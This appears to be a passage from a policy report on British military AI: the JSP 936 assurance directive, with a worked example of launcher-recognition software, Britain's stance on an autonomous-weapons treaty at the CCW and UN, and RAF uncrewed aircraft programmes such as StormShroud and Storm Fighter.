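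- recognising the launcher
- checking who else is nearby
- judging whether the attack is worth the expected civilian harm.

In advisory mode, the software does the first task and the operator can do the other two. In automatic mode, the software recognises the launcher but isn't designed to detect a family beside it, so the commander who marked the area must judge the danger to civilians in advance. If the commander assumed that the software would check for bystanders, and the engineers assumed that the commander had chosen an empty area, nobody has done the second task. The analysis is meant to catch this kind of mistake before anyone fires.

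The team must also limit what the software can do, for example by place, time or function. A functional limit might allow the software to select only two types of launcher, or require it to ignore any object it cannot classify with high confidence. The ministry values these limits partly because they make the risk easier to calculate. For instance, engineers can estimate the danger to traffic on one stretch of road at night far better than the danger to traffic in general.

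### Testing in the right conditions, and in the wrong ones

Engineers often cannot explain why a neural network, software that learns patterns from examples, labelled a particular object as a launcher. The ministry accepts this, but it wants people to understand the overall performance and risk of such a system, so it relies heavily on testing.

The tests centre on the operational design domain, the conditions in which engineers have designed the AI to work and shown that it works acceptably. For the launcher software, the domain might be dry weather over farmland, by day or night, at a range of two to ten kilometres, with one model of camera and three types of launcher. The team must define these conditions clearly and communicate them to the operators and the people who own the risk.

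The domain differs from the area that a commander marks on a map. A commander could lawfully limit an attack to a snow-covered valley even if the software had never been trained or tested on launchers in snow, and the evidence that the software works would not apply there. The ministry warns that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside its domain or guarantee that it will make no errors inside it.

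The team must keep three separate sets of data: one to train the software, one to test it during development and one for a separate team to verify the result. Where possible, the verification data should be collected separately. If all the pictures came from one week on one training range, the software might have learned to recognise the range's concrete parking bays instead of the launchers. It could then pass every test but fail to recognise a launcher parked in a field.

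The ministry also advises that engineers may need to include rare objects in the training data more often than they occur in real life, so that the software learns to recognise them. This helps the training but can make the results look better than they are.

Suppose the test pictures show 500 launchers and 500 lorries. The software finds every launcher and mistakes only 1% of the lorries for launchers, so 500 of the 505 boxes it draws are correct. If the real area contains five launchers and 500 lorries, the same error rates would produce ten boxes, five of them around lorries. An operator might reject those five, but in automatic mode the system could attack them all. The ministry tells teams that data "should" reflect how often things occur in the real world, but does not require it.

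The team must set performance targets and show that the software meets them, with confidence that matches the risk of failure. JSP 936 gives no figures for this, but engineers can estimate how much testing they need. If software makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, they can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. To show that it mistakes fewer than one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher, they would need about 3,000 trials without an error. Three thousand pictures of the same ten lorries would not be enough, because the trials would not be independent.

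Where AI replaces or assists people, the team must also consider whether the existing performance target is still acceptable. If trained operators mistake one lorry in 200 for a launcher, a team might propose the same rate for the software. The ministry allows this where the old target is good enough. That target might not be good enough for automatic mode, because every aircraft that carries the same software could repeat the same mistake.

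Tests must cover the whole design domain, including its boundaries and realistic unusual cases. They must also show that the AI behaves safely when inputs fall outside the domain. The launcher team might test snow, smoke, a wooden decoy and a lorry carrying long pipes. A safe response to an unfamiliar object might be to label it "unknown" and not send its position to a weapon.

An enemy who learned that smoke made the software stop could protect every launcher with smoke. The ministry asks teams to think carefully about whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational" (carry on despite the fault), but it does not say which a weapon should do. A team could reasonably let the camera software carry on in advisory mode, where an operator can reject a bad box, and make it stop in automatic mode.

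After an update, the team must test the software's old abilities as well as its new ones. Software that learns to recognise a fourth type of launcher may get worse at recognising the first three, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting.

### Watching the system and taking it out of use

Once the software is in service, its users must monitor whether its surroundings still match the design domain and whether it still performs acceptably. The ministry leaves them to choose an appropriate rate for each check. A yearly check might suit personnel software, but the launcher software might need checking more often, because one snowfall could make last week's results useless.

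*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, by the American think tank CSIS, warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use because the data and the enemy's behaviour change. CSIS also found that the duty to monitor performance had not yet led to concrete contract terms. A team that wants a supplier to provide monthly performance data or retrain the software within a week therefore has to negotiate those terms itself.

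If AI supports an important or risky decision, a relevant expert should make additional checks of its output. An intelligence analyst could do this in advisory mode. In automatic mode, no person reviews the software's choice of target before the weapon is fired, so an expert could check it only after the attack. Because the expert check is a "should", a commander could follow every "must" on monitoring without having an expert check the target before an attack.

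The duty to stop is firmer. Those responsible must safely stop using or developing a system if significant harm is imminent, if severe harm is already happening or if there is a catastrophic risk. They must also withdraw an operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds, and keep it out of use until it has been reviewed at the appropriate level. If the launcher software attacked two lorries in a week, the RAF would have to withdraw it while engineers looked for the fault.

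This rule can halt a project, but only if someone notices the problem. A pilot far from the target may see only that the weapon hit something hot and about the right size. The directive also does not identify who must order the halt. The project may resume once people can manage the risk sufficiently, so the rule does not ban the design.

### When a team cannot comply

The ministry recognises that some AI will be unable to meet some of the requirements. In that case the team may "tailor" the directive, but must assess the additional risk and manage it along with the project's other ethical risks.

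Suppose the launcher team has only 40 pictures of one rare launcher and cannot get more, so it cannot properly test the software on that launcher across the whole design domain. A sensible use of tailoring would be to generate artificial pictures, record the remaining doubt and let the software select that launcher only in advisory mode. The team could also remove the launcher from the design domain, and then it would not need to tailor anything.

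The tailoring clause does not list any requirements that a team must never tailor, so on its face a team could try to use it to escape the duty to state where human involvement occurs. That would be hard to defend, because the ministry's reason for allowing tailoring is that the nature of AI creates difficulties, such as tracing a learned behaviour back to a written requirement. Nothing about a neural network prevents a team from writing down who is accountable for it. A team also cannot use tailoring to set aside the law or the 2022 policy statement.

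Tailoring also has a limit. If the problems in checking an AI system create too much risk, the team must not adopt AI for that purpose. The ministry leaves the team and its approvers to judge how much risk is too much.

In a cover note, the ministry described JSP 936 as "in many ways" an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. It said that organisations that could not yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how they would comply. It also did not want the directive to hamper research by accident.

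Together, the note and the tailoring clause weaken the word "must". A team has to either meet a compulsory requirement or show that it understands and is addressing the risk of not meeting it. For a new kind of software, this is more honest than demanding tests that nobody knows how to run. It also means that an outsider cannot infer from JSP 936 alone that a particular weapon has passed every test in it.

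Some of the missing tools have since appeared. The practitioner's handbook contains templates for "model cards", which record a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and "system cards", which do the same for the larger system around it. The launcher team would need both, because the model card would cover how well the software recognises launchers but not whether the operator has time to check. The handbook also sets out when a team should escalate a problem. But Whittaker noted that its section on law, ethics and governance was still unfinished.

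The tools do not yet establish how much evidence is enough. In June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty in applying Part 1, including whether evidence is adequate and how people and AI interact. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they concluded that JSP 936 provided a foundation but needed better methods and guidance.

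### Is the 2024 text still current?

The ministry's two-yearly review of JSP 936 was due by November 2026. No version later than 1.1 appears to be public. In April 2026, the policy database AGORA still listed version 1.1, under the title *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*. In July, an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, cited that version as the British standard. Both sources predate the deadline, and the ministry could have completed a review without changing the text or publishing the result.

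The ministry has changed a good deal since 2024. In April 2025 the government announced what it called the deepest defence reforms for 50 years (UK Parliament, *Defence Reform*, 2025). The reforms created four large budget holders, one each under the permanent secretary, the Chief of the Defence Staff, the National Armaments Director and the Chief of Defence Nuclear.

The approval table in JSP 936 assigns moderate and minor risks to "Top Level Budget" organisations, a term from the old structure. The armaments director's group would probably manage the purchase of the launcher software, and the RAF, which now comes under the Chief of the Defence Staff, would use it. The published text does not make clear whether a moderate risk now belongs to one of the four new budget holders or to a smaller organisation within one of them. At handover, the Responsible AI Senior Officer on the development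 side must ensure that the receiving organisation has proper lines of accountability, and the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk.

At least one of the bodies named for major risks still exists. The Ministry of Defence's *Accounting Officer System Statement* (2026) describes the Investment Approvals Committee as the senior body for decisions on major investments. The permanent secretary is formally its chair, but the Director General Finance normally chairs it except for the most significant decisions. The statement does not include the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee among the main boards and committees it describes.

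That account also does not mention a second permanent secretary, the official who must still approve critical and severe risks under the published directive (version 1.1). The ministry may have kept the post, or it may have reassigned the duties internally, most naturally to the permanent secretary.

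## Why does Britain oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons?

Britain has not joined the 130 states that, by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots' count, favour a binding agreement on autonomous weapons (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Both Conservative and Labour ministers have said that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. A treaty would bind the whole country, and a government could leave it only by withdrawing publicly, whereas the Ministry of Defence can rewrite JSP 936 whenever it chooses.

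The latest attempt to start treaty negotiations failed in Geneva on 21 November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that, after a week of argument over a new protocol, the member states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

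Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames Russia and the United States for the result and does not mention the British delegation. Britain has opposed a treaty more quietly than those two countries. Recent British ministers have said that the law is adequate and that Geneva is the right place to talk, but have avoided saying that the talks should become treaty negotiations.

### The case from British ministers

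In a December 2025 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2025), Baroness Chapman, a Foreign Office minister, called existing humanitarian law "a robust and adaptable framework" that already covers the use of AI in war. She wanted international discussions to focus on norms of use and on promoting lawful design. She described this as Britain's "current view" and said the government kept the discussions under regular review, so the position could change.

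Britain's legal argument is that humanitarian law governs what a weapon does, whatever technology it uses. An attack on a hospital is unlawful whether a pilot or a neural network selected the target. The Ministry of Defence relied on this point in its 2022 policy statement. A treaty would add little if existing law already forbids the conduct that people fear.

British officials also doubt that anyone can write a lasting definition of autonomous weapons. A ban based on today's software might not cover what is developed in the next decade, and a broader ban could include weapons that navies have relied on for years. For example, a ban on every weapon that attacks without further human intervention would require Britain to remove the Phalanx gun from its ships.

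This objection is weaker than it appears, because a treaty can define a weapon by its function or purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers toxic chemicals according to what people intend to do with them, so it applies even to poisons that nobody had invented when states signed it. Richard Moyes's sensor-based description of autonomous weapons does not mention AI and would not quickly become outdated either. It would include Phalanx, but a treaty could regulate Phalanx without banning it.

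Another argument concerns which states take part. In November 2025, a member of parliament asked whether the Foreign Office supported negotiations for a treaty in 2027. Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, replied that the CCW was the appropriate forum and called it "inclusive, expert and consensus based". The United States, Russia, China and Israel all belong to it, and under the consensus rule none of them has to accept a text it dislikes. The reasoning is that a rule would restrain only the states that join it, so it might change how these four fight only if they accept it. The Ministry of Defence made the same point more bluntly in its 2024 warning to the Lords about a ban.

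Britain prefers norms to a treaty, meaning shared expectations about how armed forces behave. States might agree, for instance, that a commander should always set a time limit on a weapon that searches for its own targets. Officers could start following this norm the next day, without waiting for states to ratify it.

The government formed in summer 2026 has continued this work. In an October answer recorded in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), the minister Uma Kumaran explained how Britain was cooperating with other countries to regulate military AI. She listed a UN resolution that Britain had co-sponsored, work with NATO, and the Responsible AI in the Military Domain process, a series of international meetings. She did not mention a treaty on autonomous weapons. The question was about military AI in general, so the omission proves little, but her answer gave no sign of a new policy.

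### Describing unlawful weapons without banning new ones

Britain accepts that some autonomous weapons would be unlawful. In the 2022 policy statement, the Ministry of Defence offered to work with other states to describe the characteristics that would make a weapon inherently incapable of complying with humanitarian law.

A drone that attacked anything warm inside a city would be indiscriminate because nobody could direct it at soldiers and away from civilians, so existing law already forbids it. An agreed description of such weapons would help lawyers recognise them early and make it harder for another state to claim that its version was legal, but it would not make any lawful weapon unlawful.

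A new prohibition could outlaw weapons that may be lawful today. For example, an automatic gun might guard a fenced strip along a front line and shoot any soldier who enters. It may be lawful under today's rules if no civilians can get in and it can reliably recognise people who are wounded or surrendering. A treaty that banned autonomous weapons from targeting people would outlaw the gun however well it worked. Britain's offer covers the city drone but leaves the gun to a legal review.

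In 2023, Britain joined the United States, Japan, Australia and other allies in proposing draft articles on this basis to the CCW's expert group. The articles ruled out autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians, and weapons whose attacks would invariably cause excessive civilian harm. They also listed precautions, such as limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an operation. The prohibitions came from existing law, but the articles were useful because they set out in some detail how its general rules apply to autonomous weapons.

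In Annex C of its 2022 statement, the Ministry of Defence argued that a lack of human involvement makes a weapon unlawful. This implies that Britain already believes the law requires human involvement, and a treaty could state that requirement outright. Britain's objection must then be to how other states would word it, or to how courts and rivals would later interpret it.

### Britain's record in Geneva

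Member states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade, and since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts. At one of the group's earlier meetings, Britain said in a working paper that existing international law was sufficient, according to UNA-UK, a charity that campaigns on United Nations matters. UNA-UK did not include Britain among the states most strongly opposed to any new measure, which it listed as Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

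By December 2021, UNA-UK had listed Britain with the United States, India and Russia in a small group of states that had used the consensus rule to block progress. The experts sent no recommendation to that month's review conference, although most states had asked for treaty negotiations.

In *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Article 36 described Britain's contributions over the previous decade as constructive on the constraints that autonomous weapons need. But it criticised the Conservative government for seeing no need to put those constraints into new law.

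In 2023 the member states, including Britain, strengthened the experts' mandate, asking them to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch chair put these elements into a "rolling text", a draft that he revised from one session to the next.

In September 2024 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, raised expectations of a change when he told the UN General Assembly that armies were deploying AI "without agreed rules" and promised that Britain would lead again. When a member of the Lords asked whether this meant support for a treaty, the defence minister Lord Coaker answered by describing the 2023 mandate.

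In September 2025, a group of 42 states led by Brazil declared that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. France, Germany and more than a dozen other NATO members signed, as did Italy, one of Britain's partners in GCAP. Britain did not, as Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* points out. Four months earlier, Britain had helped to lead a joint statement in New York that called the CCW the world's best chance of an outcome. Article 36 believes that statement was meant to keep the subject out of New York. That is a campaign group's reading of British motives, but Britain's insistence on Geneva as the place for progress is awkward to reconcile with its absence from the main attempt to make progress there.

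In a working paper that November, the United Kingdom (2025) called the rolling text the expert group's "best opportunity" to fulfil its mandate. But it proposed using the text for "further discussions and deliberations", whereas the 42 states had asked for negotiations. It wanted more work, especially on how to characterise autonomous weapons and how humanitarian law applies to them.

Support for negotiations grew quickly without Britain. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 46 states in favour of negotiating from the rolling text at the end of 2025 and 76 by September 2026. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. The organisation also identified the 26 states that spoke most at the experts' meeting in March 2026, including Britain. Thirteen of them supported a legal instrument, eight did not and five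 had not declared a position, so the most active states were much more divided than the total of 130 suggests.

The expert group finished its work on 4 September 2026 and adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to delegates. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that the Dutch government welcomed the agreement among 128 countries as a breakthrough. Løvold called the final report heavily watered down. Both descriptions can be right, because the experts agreed on a set of elements for an instrument for the first time, but weakened the text to do so.

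### The November 2026 conference

The review conference then had to decide what to do with the elements. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and four other states proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 to produce a draft protocol, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.

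Løvold's account of the last two days shows how little of that survived:

- By Thursday evening, some delegates wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and a heavily qualified sentence suggested that the protocol would mainly clarify or codify existing law.
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that few people in the room seemed to understand.
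- At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to the last of these phrases and said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The outcome is close to what Britain had asked for a year earlier, which was more work inside the CCW, by consensus, on a text whose legal status is unsettled. This does not show that British delegates argued for it that night. But the states that wanted a treaty had to make their concessions to Russia and the United States, and Britain had not joined the 2025 declaration that might have made the majority look stronger.

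### How Britain has voted in New York

The General Assembly cannot make binding law on weapons, but its votes show governments' positions. Its disarmament committee, the First Committee, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023, and the full Assembly votes on it some weeks later.

| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The Secretary-General should collect states' views and report | 164 | 5 | 8 |
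| 2024 | States should hold informal consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | CCW members should complete the set of elements, with a view to future negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | CCW members should advance to negotiations on an instrument | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Britain has not voted against any of the four resolutions, and it voted for those of 2023 and 2024. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents in 2026 as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, so Britain voted in favour, abstained or did not vote that year.

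Voting for the 2026 resolution would not have committed Britain to a treaty, because the resolution called for "an instrument", which could be a set of voluntary guidelines. Russia and the United States voted against it even though both have said they would prefer guidelines. Britain has avoided siding with them in public.

British voters may be keener on a treaty than their ministers. Løvold cites a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. In it, 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons. But "control" could mean many things, so the figure is weak evidence of which weapons the public would give up.

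### The two-tier proposal

Most supporters of a treaty propose to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, an approach that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has promoted since 2021.

The ban would cover weapons that target people and weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. Edwards reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for a similar ban on autonomous weapons that target people, "whether by design or in practice", and on systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

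For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use. It would generally keep these weapons away from civilians, and it would require people to supervise them and be able to step in or switch them off.

The automatic gun on the fenced strip would be banned, and so would a drone that went on learning after launch until its owners could no longer predict what it would attack. A ship could keep its Phalanx gun. A drone that hunts listed types of radar would probably remain legal in an empty desert if somebody could supervise it. If it flew over farmland and out of radio contact, both its location and the lack of supervision could make it illegal.

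The second tier resembles JSP 936 in its limits on place, time and function and its standard of "meaningful human control". The ICRC used the same phrase in a statement of 18 November 2026 urging the states meeting in Geneva to preserve such control over the use of force. Britain accepts the standard as an instruction to its own staff but resists making it an international obligation.

The rolling text was closer still to British policy. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports a debate over the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which is nearly the British formula. The draft also lacked a ban on weapons that target people, an omission that Article 36 regretted. Britain had much less reason to oppose this text than the campaigners' own proposals, so its reluctance to negotiate is hard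 to explain by the content alone.

The remaining difference is that JSP 936 lets the ministry decide how much supervision is needed, whereas a treaty could require Britain to keep a live link to a weapon, or to keep it away from civilians, even in a war where British commanders thought neither was practical.

### Accountability and predictability

Campaigners argue that autonomous weapons make it hard to hold anyone responsible. For example, a commander might lawfully send a drone to attack radars, and the drone might mistake a school bus with a rooftop aerial for one. To convict the commander of a war crime, a court would generally have to prove that they intended an unlawful attack or knew it would happen. The drone itself cannot be prosecuted, and its engineers did not choose the bus as a target.

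Britain replies that people remain accountable through the chain of command. This partly addresses the problem, since an officer will have to explain what happened and may lose a career over it. But it does not guarantee that anyone will be criminally liable, because existing law does not punish every honest mistake, even when a human pilot makes it. The disagreement is therefore about whether the law should treat an unforeseen error by software differently from one by a person.

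A treaty would not automatically settle that. A rule limiting the drone to an area without roads would help more, because the bus would not be there. It would also make a court's job simpler, since it is easier to prove that someone ignored a known limit than that they intended to kill civilians.

The ICRC argues that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to foresee because the people who launch one do not choose the particular target or the moment of attack. The ministry accepts that individual actions are hard to foresee, but believes that testing and preset limits can keep the overall risk acceptable. This dispute over predictability is partly about facts, so more evidence could narrow it. If a drone made no serious errors in thousands of realistic trials, the ICRC's concern would be weaker for those conditions. If it did well on a British range but badly in Ukraine, the ministry's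 confidence would look misplaced.

Evidence would not settle the whole dispute, because some supporters of a ban would object to a machine that selects people to kill even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers. The British case does not really answer that objection, since it is based on the effects of weapons.

### Would a treaty without Russia be worth having?

The ICRC points out that states banned blinding lasers in a 1995 protocol to the CCW, before they were widely used, and argues that the dangers of autonomous weapons will be much harder to contain once those weapons are common. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much, and a blinding laser is a recognisable object. Autonomy is software that can go into almost any weapon, and forces in Ukraine already have strong reasons to use it, because it keeps a drone working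 after the enemy has jammed its radio link.

Britain argues that voluntary norms can include states that would never sign a ban. Critics answer that a state can abandon a norm as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Both points are fair, particularly for Russia, which would probably stay outside a treaty and would probably ignore a norm. Neither approach would make Russian drones safer, so either would mainly affect countries that take their commitments seriously, the companies that supply them, and governments that have not yet decided what to buy.

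Britain has not always required the major military powers to take part before it supports a weapons treaty. It belongs to the treaties that ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, which states negotiated outside the CCW and which the United States, Russia and China have never joined. In its November 2025 working paper, Britain called those treaties a crucial part of humanitarian disarmament and promised to keep urging others to join.

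Recent decisions to leave the landmine treaty also support British caution. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty that binds countries but not their rivals may not last once those countries feel threatened, and autonomous drones are likely to matter more in a future war than landmines.

In December 2023 the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems tried to avoid the dispute by urging the government to speed up work on an effective agreement, whether a binding treaty or non-binding measures that clarified existing law. The ministry's reply concentrated on the dangers of a ban, which are not an argument against the non-binding agreement ministers say they want. After the November 2026 conference, even a non-binding agreement depends on every other CCW member agreeing.

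States that want a treaty can try to avoid the veto by using Article 8 of the convention (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Any member may propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of members (at least 65) agree, the UN Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference open to all states. The 70 members that had backed negotiations by September 2026 would be enough if all of them were willing to go ahead without Russia and the United States. Some may not be, because they endorsed negotiation within the CCW's usual consensus process.

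If such a conference met, Britain could attend and try to protect weapons such as Phalanx, or stay away and have no say in the text. It would not have to sign the treaty, but if France, Germany and Italy did, British forces would have to fight beside allies whose drones followed stricter rules than British ones.

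## What uncrewed combat aircraft is Britain building?

Britain has one type of uncrewed combat aircraft in service, a small propeller-driven drone named StormShroud that jams radars. The British company BAE Systems has also built a prototype of an armed jet, Brontanax, but has not yet flown it. Storm Fighter, the programme that would put such jets into RAF squadrons, has a budget, but the ministry had not issued formal requirements when it announced the programme's name in July 2026. Officials have said a lot about what these aircraft will carry and when they will fly, but much less about which decisions the aircraft will make without a person.

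### Taranis and Mosquito

Two earlier projects ended without an aircraft in service. BAE Systems built Taranis, a stealthy flying-wing jet, to test whether Britain could make an uncrewed combat aircraft. It first flew in August 2013, in Australia, with a test pilot commanding it from the ground. Little is public about what it did by itself, so it is weak evidence of how much control the RAF would give to software.

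With Project Mosquito, the RAF wanted a cheaper aircraft that could fly beside its fighters. In 2021 Spirit AeroSystems won a contract to build a prototype, which was to fly by 2023. The defence news site TWZ reported in *UK Unveils Storm Fighter Loyal Wingman Program* that the ministry expected the eventual drone to shoot down enemy aircraft and survive attacks by surface-to-air missiles. This plan did not necessarily conflict with the ministry's 2017 statement against developing armed autonomous aircraft, because the ministry then defined "autonomous" very narrowly. The project ended before anyone had to explain whether Mosquito's software could decide to shoot.

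On 24 June 2022, the ministry announced that Mosquito would not go beyond the design phase. It had made the decision jointly with its industrial partners after a review, according to Shephard Media's *StormFighter [UK]* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Drones, fighters, armored vehicles* quotes the official argument that further investment no longer made "a huge amount of sense". TWZ suspects that the budget, about £30 million over three years, was too small for the project's aims. That is plausible, because BAE has since spent several hundred million pounds of its own money to get Brontanax to the prototype stage.

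### The RAF's 2024 strategy

The Royal Air Force's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*, published in March 2024, defined these platforms as uncrewed vehicles that "demonstrate autonomous behaviour" and can work with other assets. The definition does not require the aircraft to be fast or armed. The RAF dropped the popular name "loyal wingman" as outdated.

The strategy sorts the aircraft into three tiers:

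- Tier 1, disposable: the aircraft lasts for one mission or very few.
- Tier 2, attritable: the RAF expects the aircraft to survive its mission but can accept losing it.
- Tier 3, survivable: the aircraft is so valuable that its loss would significantly affect how the RAF fights.

The tiers rank aircraft by value, so an aircraft's tier doesn't indicate how closely people will control it. A disposable drone might choose its own target, while a survivable one might need a remote pilot throughout.

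The RAF planned to operate Tier 1 aircraft by the end of 2024. By 2030 it wanted Tier 2 aircraft to be a critical part of its combat force, and by 2035 it wanted its drones to work seamlessly with the GCAP fighter. It had studied using them to relay data, act as decoys, jam air defences, and find and attack targets deep inside defended areas. Its early analysis suggested that the more capable Tier 2 aircraft might be useful mainly for adding numbers rather than for any particular autonomous ability.

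The strategy briefly describes what the drones should do by themselves. The Royal Air Force wants them to carry out "assigned or commanded tasks without continuous human control", including restoring abilities that their network has lost. For example, if an enemy shot down the only drone relaying messages for a group, another might take over without an order. The RAF also wants the drones to process sensor data on board and recognise targets automatically.

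"Without continuous human control" could describe very different arrangements. A pilot could order a drone to search a valley, do something else for ten minutes and then approve or refuse an attack on the radar it had found. It could also describe a drone that found the radar and attacked it during those ten minutes. Automatic target recognition does not settle which arrangement is meant, because software that recognises a radar may or may not have permission to fire at it. The RAF did not say who would give that permission. In the foreword, Air Vice-Marshal Lincoln Taylor listed the "debate on ethical and legal employment" among the questions the RAF still had to resolve.

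The strategy's glossary defines "fully autonomous", the term in Britain's pledge not to develop such weapons. The RAF took its definition from a 2019 ministry taxonomy, in which a fully autonomous system makes its own decisions "in all conditions, without human supervision". A system that does so only in conditions set by a human operator is "highly autonomous". If "fully autonomous" has the same meaning in the pledge, the pledge does not cover a drone that hunts radars unsupervised inside a marked area, because a person has set the conditions. However, the RAF offered these as suggested definitions for its own work on drones, and the ministry has not said that the pledge relies on them.

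The RAF also warned that, on very dangerous operations, it might have to "modify, adjust, or dispense with" some of the regulation that normally applies when it acquires equipment. It had in mind a war in which approving equipment slowly could lead to more deaths than approving it hastily. International law would still apply. The RAF did not say whether it might also relax or drop the ministry's checks on AI, which became public eight months later in JSP 936.

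### StormShroud

StormShroud is the only aircraft from this plan that the RAF has brought into service. It has a wingspan of 3.5 metres, and its crew launch it from a catapult and recover it by parachute and airbag. It is unarmed and carries a jammer named BriteStorm, which disrupts enemy radars so that Typhoons and F-35s are harder to shoot down.

It cruises at 46 knots (85 kilometres an hour), roughly a tenth of a fighter's speed, so it cannot fly in formation with the fighters it protects. The crew must launch it well before the fighters arrive or from somewhere close to the enemy radars.

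The Royal Air Force article *StormShroud Takes Flight* dates the drone's entry into service to May 2025. 216 Squadron first flew it the following month, over a range in Cumbria, and had several flying at once over Salisbury Plain by December. But the UK Government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen armed forces* records that ministers promised to bring StormShroud into service "this year" when they published their investment plan in the summer of 2026. The most likely explanation is that the RAF counts from the day the squadron received the aircraft, and ministers from the day it will be ready for war.

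StormShroud's autonomy is partly secret and partly unfinished. In *Unmanned Air Systems*, a written answer to Parliament, Pollard (2025) said that a ground station can control the drone directly or that it can "operate autonomously at range", where it confuses or jams radars. He withheld the exact behaviour because publishing it would harm the armed forces. He added that StormShroud did not yet work autonomously with other collaborative platforms because there were no others. By 2026 the RAF had only begun to develop the "advanced autonomy" that it said would make such aircraft "game-changing".

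The secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew when the drone switched its jammer on and off could plan around it. But it means outsiders cannot tell whether the drone itself selects radars to jam or follows a list loaded before take-off.

The RAF announced two more uncrewed aircraft at the conference where Pollard named Storm Fighter. Storm Chrome will be another electronic warfare drone. Storm Fire will be a one-way attack drone with a range of 1,000 miles, more like a cruise missile than a drone that accompanies crewed aircraft.

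### Storm Fighter

*The Defence Investment Plan* (UK Government, 2026), published on 30 June, allocates £300 million over four years to a new programme of collaborative combat aircraft. Ministers aim to have a "concept demonstrator" flying "by at least 2030" and hope to provide "autonomous capability for every combat air squadron" in the early 2030s.

Three weeks later, Streeting brought the timetable forward in a speech at the Farnborough air show. He said he wanted a demonstrator in the air in 2027 and Storm Fighter in operation by the end of the decade. BAE had already built a demonstrator, which made the 2027 date easier to promise.

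In July 2026, Pollard said in written answers that UK Defence Journal reported that the drones would start "in the Air-to-Air role", fighting other aircraft, and would help to defend against aircraft and missiles through the 2030s. He said the ministry was still considering which autonomy, engines and payloads would work best. Starting with air combat matters for human control because a drone that attacks enemy fighters over the sea will usually have fewer civilians near its targets than one that attacks radars on land, although airliners and helicopters also cross the sea.

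BAE has suggested a price about a quarter that of a Typhoon, or roughly $28.5 million per aircraft by TWZ's estimate. At that price, the £300 million budget would buy only about 14 aircraft, with nothing left for development. Shephard Media estimates that Britain needs 490 drones, two for each of its fighters, at a total cost of $3.2 billion. That estimate assumes a price of about $6.5 million each. At BAE's suggested price, 490 drones would cost about $14 billion.

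The drones' price affects how the RAF could use them. In its 2024 strategy, the RAF said it could tolerate losing drones, partly because it expected each to cost about a tenth as much as a crewed aircraft. Commanders may be less willing to risk a drone that costs a quarter as much. A senior RAF official told the July conference that the drones had to be "good enough" and "cheap enough". The official said Britain should "rip up" its programme and start again if a drone cost three-quarters as much as an F-35.

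Britain had not chosen an aircraft by 9 November 2026, when Shephard Media last reviewed the programme and forecast a contract in 2028. The main contenders so far are Brontanax and the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed in Australia and displayed at Farnborough with a Meteor air-to-air missile. Choosing a foreign aircraft would raise the question of whose rules its software follows.

### Brontanax

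BAE unveiled Brontanax at Farnborough on 22 July 2026, after four years of secret work at Warton in Lancashire. The aircraft is about the size of the Hawk, the RAF's jet trainer. It has an internal weapons bay and a shape designed to be hard to see on radar.

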